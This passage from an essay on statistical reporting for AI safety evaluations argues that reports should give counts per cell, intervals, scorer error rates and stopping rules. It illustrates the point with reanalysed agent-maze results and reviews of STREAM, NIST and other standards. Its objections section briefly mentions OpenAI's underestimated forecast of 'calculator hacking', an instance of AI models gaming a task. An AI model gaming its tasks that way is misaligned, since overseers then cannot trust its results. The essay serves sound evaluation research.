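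The key-and-door test is reported without a number. Agent A probably had about 240 rollouts in a cell where agent B had one, and readers shouldn't have to work this out from the third decimal place.

### What to state, and why

| The report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Failures and rollouts in each cell and each condition | A total of 1,000 can include a cell with one rollout |
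| How the experimenter drew the rollouts, and which ones share a scenario, template or seed | Forty repeats of 25 scenarios look like 1,000 independent rollouts |
| Which cells the experimenter forced | Readers may confuse conditional and interventional probabilities, or take the share of forced situations for their natural frequency |
| The interval rule, its level, and whether it has one end or two | After 250 clean rollouts, the upper end is 0.92% for a one-sided 90% bound and 1.46% for a two-sided 95% interval |
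| The prior, if there is one | Readers may take an imaginary failure for a real one |
| When and why the experimenter stopped | A laboratory that tests until the result looks good will release unsafe agents too often |
| The scorer's sensitivity and specificity in each condition, with the counts behind them | The scorer may have created the effect |
| The smallest effect that the study had a good chance of detecting | "No effect" may mean that the study was too small to find one |
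| An upper bound wherever there were no failures | Readers may take zero to mean never |

Some of these items are only a convenience, because readers can use the counts to compute any interval, replace the prior, and work out the upper bound and the smallest detectable effect. But nobody outside the laboratory can work out which cells it forced, how it grouped the rollouts, why it stopped sampling or how often its scorer is wrong. If space is short, the report should keep the counts and those four facts.

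A report can state the facts needed to judge its causal claim in a few lines: "We ran 250 independent scenarios once with an added instruction and once without it, as planned in advance. The scorer flagged 5 rollouts with the instruction and none without it. In a separate check, it caught 18 of 20 known failures and flagged none of 300 acceptable rollouts."

A reader can see from this that all five flags fall in discordant pairs, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0625. The reader can also see that scorer error, which the p-value does not account for, could explain some of the flags. A scorer with no false alarms in 300 acceptable rollouts could still have a false alarm rate of up to 1 per cent, enough to produce two or three of the five. Someone should read those five rollouts before the report claims anything about the instruction.

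The experimenter should calculate the smallest detectable effect from a failure rate assumed beforehand. Power calculated from the observed effect adds no information, because it is determined by the p-value.

### Three published rows with counts added

The DeepMind study's tables show how much the counts matter. One of the three rows below comes from its test of generalisation, which compared two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. One agent trained with rewards all over the room, and the other with rewards only in the southern quadrant. The analyst then moved the reward to a chosen quadrant and ran 1,000 rollouts for each agent.

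The counts and intervals are inferences, not published figures. The counts are the simplest ones that give the published probabilities under a flat prior.

| Published row | Agent | Published value | Inferred counts | Inferred 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the experimenter puts the pill on the left | A | 0.536 | All of about 250 on the left floor, fewer than 10 of about 250 on the right floor | 0.50 to 0.57 |
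| | B | 0.996 | All of about 500, half on each floor | 0.993 to 1 |
| Collects a reward that the experimenter moves to the north | Trained on the whole room | 0.985 | 262 of 265 | 0.967 to 0.998 |
| | Trained on the south | 0.230 | 57 of 250 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Gets the reward when the experimenter makes it go without the key | A | 0.497 | 242 of 243 with the door open, none of about 500 with it closed | 0.49 to 0.50 |
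| | B | 0.334 | 1 of 1 with the door open, none of about 500 with it closed | 0.01 to 0.50 |

The key-and-door intervals assume that the door is open exactly half the time. If the maze floors had also been evenly split, Agent A would have gone right in at least 49 per cent of rollouts with the pill on the right. The published figure is 47.3 per cent, so left floors probably made up 52 or 53 per cent of the mazes.

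Sampling error is far too small to undermine the conclusion that agent A relies on the floor. Moving the pill from right to left raises the agent's rate of going left from 0.527 to 0.536, a difference of 0.9 percentage points with an interval of about −0.5 to 2.3. Changing the floor from sand to grass raises that rate from 0.013 to 0.996, a difference of 98 points, plus or minus one or two. A tenth of the rollouts would have been enough to show the floor's effect.

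The other agent's failure in the north is just as well supported. Déletang and colleagues observe that its success rate declines with distance from the south, with rates of 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. But the east and west are equally far from the south. With about 250 rollouts in each quadrant, the interval for the gap between east and west is 12 to 29 points, so the gap isn't chance, and distance can't be the whole explanation. Without intervals, a reader could easily dismiss the gap as noise.

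Claims about failure rates below 1 per cent become much weaker. The agent that trained on the whole room scores between 0.985 and 0.988 in the four quadrants, or two or three failures in each. That makes about nine failures in 1,000 rollouts, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7 per cent for the overall failure rate. The data can't show whether the rate is above or below 1 per cent, or whether any quadrant is harder than another. Agent B made no errors in the maze, but that result is compatible with an error rate of one in 140 mazes. The apparent difference between agents A and B without the key is no longer supported, because agent B's interval contains agent A's.

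### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests. The standard was written with advice from 23 experts and covers benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most criteria have a minimum and a higher level that earns full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval, with its confidence level. Reports have to state the number of runs only for full credit.

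For rare behaviours, reports should reverse this order. Readers can compute an interval from the counts, but they can't check how the laboratory got its interval if the counts are missing. The number of runs also affects the maximum score, another statistic that the standard encourages, because the best of fifty runs will usually beat the best of five even if the model is the same.

One of STREAM's invented examples shows how an interval can meet the standard and still leave its meaning open. It gives a mean score of 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 42.1 to 52.5. Another example gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Two standard errors are then

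2 × 8.2/√10 = 5.2 points,

which is exactly the distance from the mean to each end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, not the error from having chosen those questions instead of others.

Other parts of STREAM suit causal claims better. A report must give results under other test conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, or state that nobody tried any. It should also state what result would have counted against its conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. For automated scoring, full credit requires a measure of the grader's agreement with human graders or another automated grader, though high agreement gives little reassurance when failures are rare.

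*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader format based on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice. Its detailed items include statistical power, optional stopping and dependence between observations, and it covers more than STREAM on these points. The format is deliberately permissive, so evaluators can leave fields blank, and the accompanying website shows readers the gaps without giving a grade. Commitments made before a run belong in a separate document, such as a preregistration (a plan that researchers file before collecting data).

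The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, in February 2026. The guidance, described in NIST's *New Report*, separates performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need wider intervals because they must also account for chance in which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

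NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models. These estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model, and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. When applied to 22 language models, they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. However, they require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. When failures are rare, those assumptions can determine the result, as in the earlier example of 25 scenarios without a failure.

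A second NIST document, the draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks in general and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on that draft. It recommends reporting an uncertainty measure and the number of trials, running a power analysis where possible, and checking automated judges against human ones. But it excludes evaluations of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and mostly leaves agents to other documents. Most causal claims about AI behaviour concern propensity or agents. Experimenters can borrow from all these standards, but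 STREAM and the network's guidance were designed for test scores, and neither requires counts for each cell of a causal comparison.

### What published reports contain

Compliance is poor even with simpler requirements. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16 per cent reported any statistics. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. The weakest areas included example questions and detailed descriptions of how the developer prompted the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which is a good reason to keep the list of requirements short.

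Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 published results against their format. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. No benchmark had a link to a preregistration. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside parties gave 16.6 per cent of them on average. The results come from leaderboards, converted test logs and community contributions, so some missing settings may appear in documents that the audit did not cover.

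The audit also shows the problem with leaving out sampling error. Where several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model's success rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs of that model under identical settings would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, and readers can't identify them without intervals.

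*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is an example of better practice. It ran seven coding models five times on each of 100 tasks. Its results table gives one interval for the score and another for variation between runs, which shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. It also lists how many tasks each model solved at least once and how many it solved all five times, so readers can tell occasional success from consistent success.

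AISI's report on its cybersecurity exercise gives enough counts to calculate an interval for the whole exercise, but readers have to subtract to find the number of affected Mythos 5 runs. A column showing the affected runs for each model would have made their uneven distribution obvious.

### Objections

A laboratory that can afford only twenty long rollouts per condition can still meet the requirements listed here, as long as its claim fits the sample. Twenty rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate. If the agent never fails without the intervention, Fisher's test reaches 80 per cent power only when the failure rate with the intervention is about 32 per cent or higher. A study of that size can still show that an intervention usually breaks an agent, which is worth publishing. It can't show that an intervention is harmless, and the report should say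 so.

A stronger objection is that intervals can give false precision when the test situations don't resemble real use. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, for example, was far too low for a reason that no interval could reflect. It is still better to state the interval and the situations it covers in the same sentence than to leave the interval out, because readers may treat a bare number as exact.

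If the experimenter drew scenarios at random from a defined pool, the report can give an interval for the whole pool. If someone wrote twelve scenarios by hand, there is no pool, and the only interval with a clear meaning is for repeated runs of those twelve. The report should give that interval and state that it doesn't extend to other scenarios.

Researchers also need freedom to explore. Déletang and colleagues start every analysis by probing the agent informally to find out which questions to ask, and requiring a fixed plan for this stage would do more harm than good. But a report is misleading if it presents an exploratory finding as the result of a planned test. Suppose an agent fails 10 per cent of the time and a researcher tries fifty edits to its prompt, with twenty rollouts each. Even if no edit has any effect, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will produce five or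 more failures, an apparent rate of 25 per cent or higher.

New rollouts solve this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the data for exploring, tuning and final testing separate, with 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. It calls this split a rule of thumb, but for rare failures the final test should get the larger share. With 1,000 scenarios, a final test on 250 could at best show that the failure rate is below 1.2 per cent, while a final test on 750 could show that it is below 0.4 per cent.

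### Claims at the strength the data allow

The examples below use the inferred counts for agents A and B and invented data for the rest. All bounds are one-sided at the 95 per cent level.

| Data | Too strong | What the report can say |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the floor changes agent A's rate of going left by 98 points, and moving the pill changes it by 0.9 (−0.5 to 2.3) | "Agent A ignores the pill." | "Agent A follows the floor. Moving the pill changes how often it goes left by less than 3 percentage points, if at all." |
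| Agent B makes no errors in 500 mazes with the pill on the left | "Agent B always finds the pill." | "Agent B made no errors in 500 mazes with the pill on the left, so its error rate in such mazes is below 0.6%. The test was too small to show whether it is below 0.1%." |
| Agent B succeeds in its only rollout without the key and with the door open | "The key matters more to agent B than to agent A." | "Agent B went without the key only once when the door was open, so we can't say how much it depends on the key." |
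| No failures in 250 rollouts with an instruction and 250 without it | "The instruction does not affect failures." | "The instruction changes the failure rate by less than 1.2 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would still fit the data." |
| No failures in 40 rollouts of each of 25 scenarios | "The agent fails less than 0.3% of the time." | "The agent did not fail in any of 25 scenarios, with 40 rollouts of each. Up to 11% of similar scenarios could still produce failures at this level of testing." |
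| The worst of 50 prompt edits gives 5 failures in 20 rollouts, against a usual rate of 10% | "This edit more than doubles the failure rate." | "We tried 50 edits, and this one had the most failures (5 of 20). We have not yet tested it on new rollouts." |
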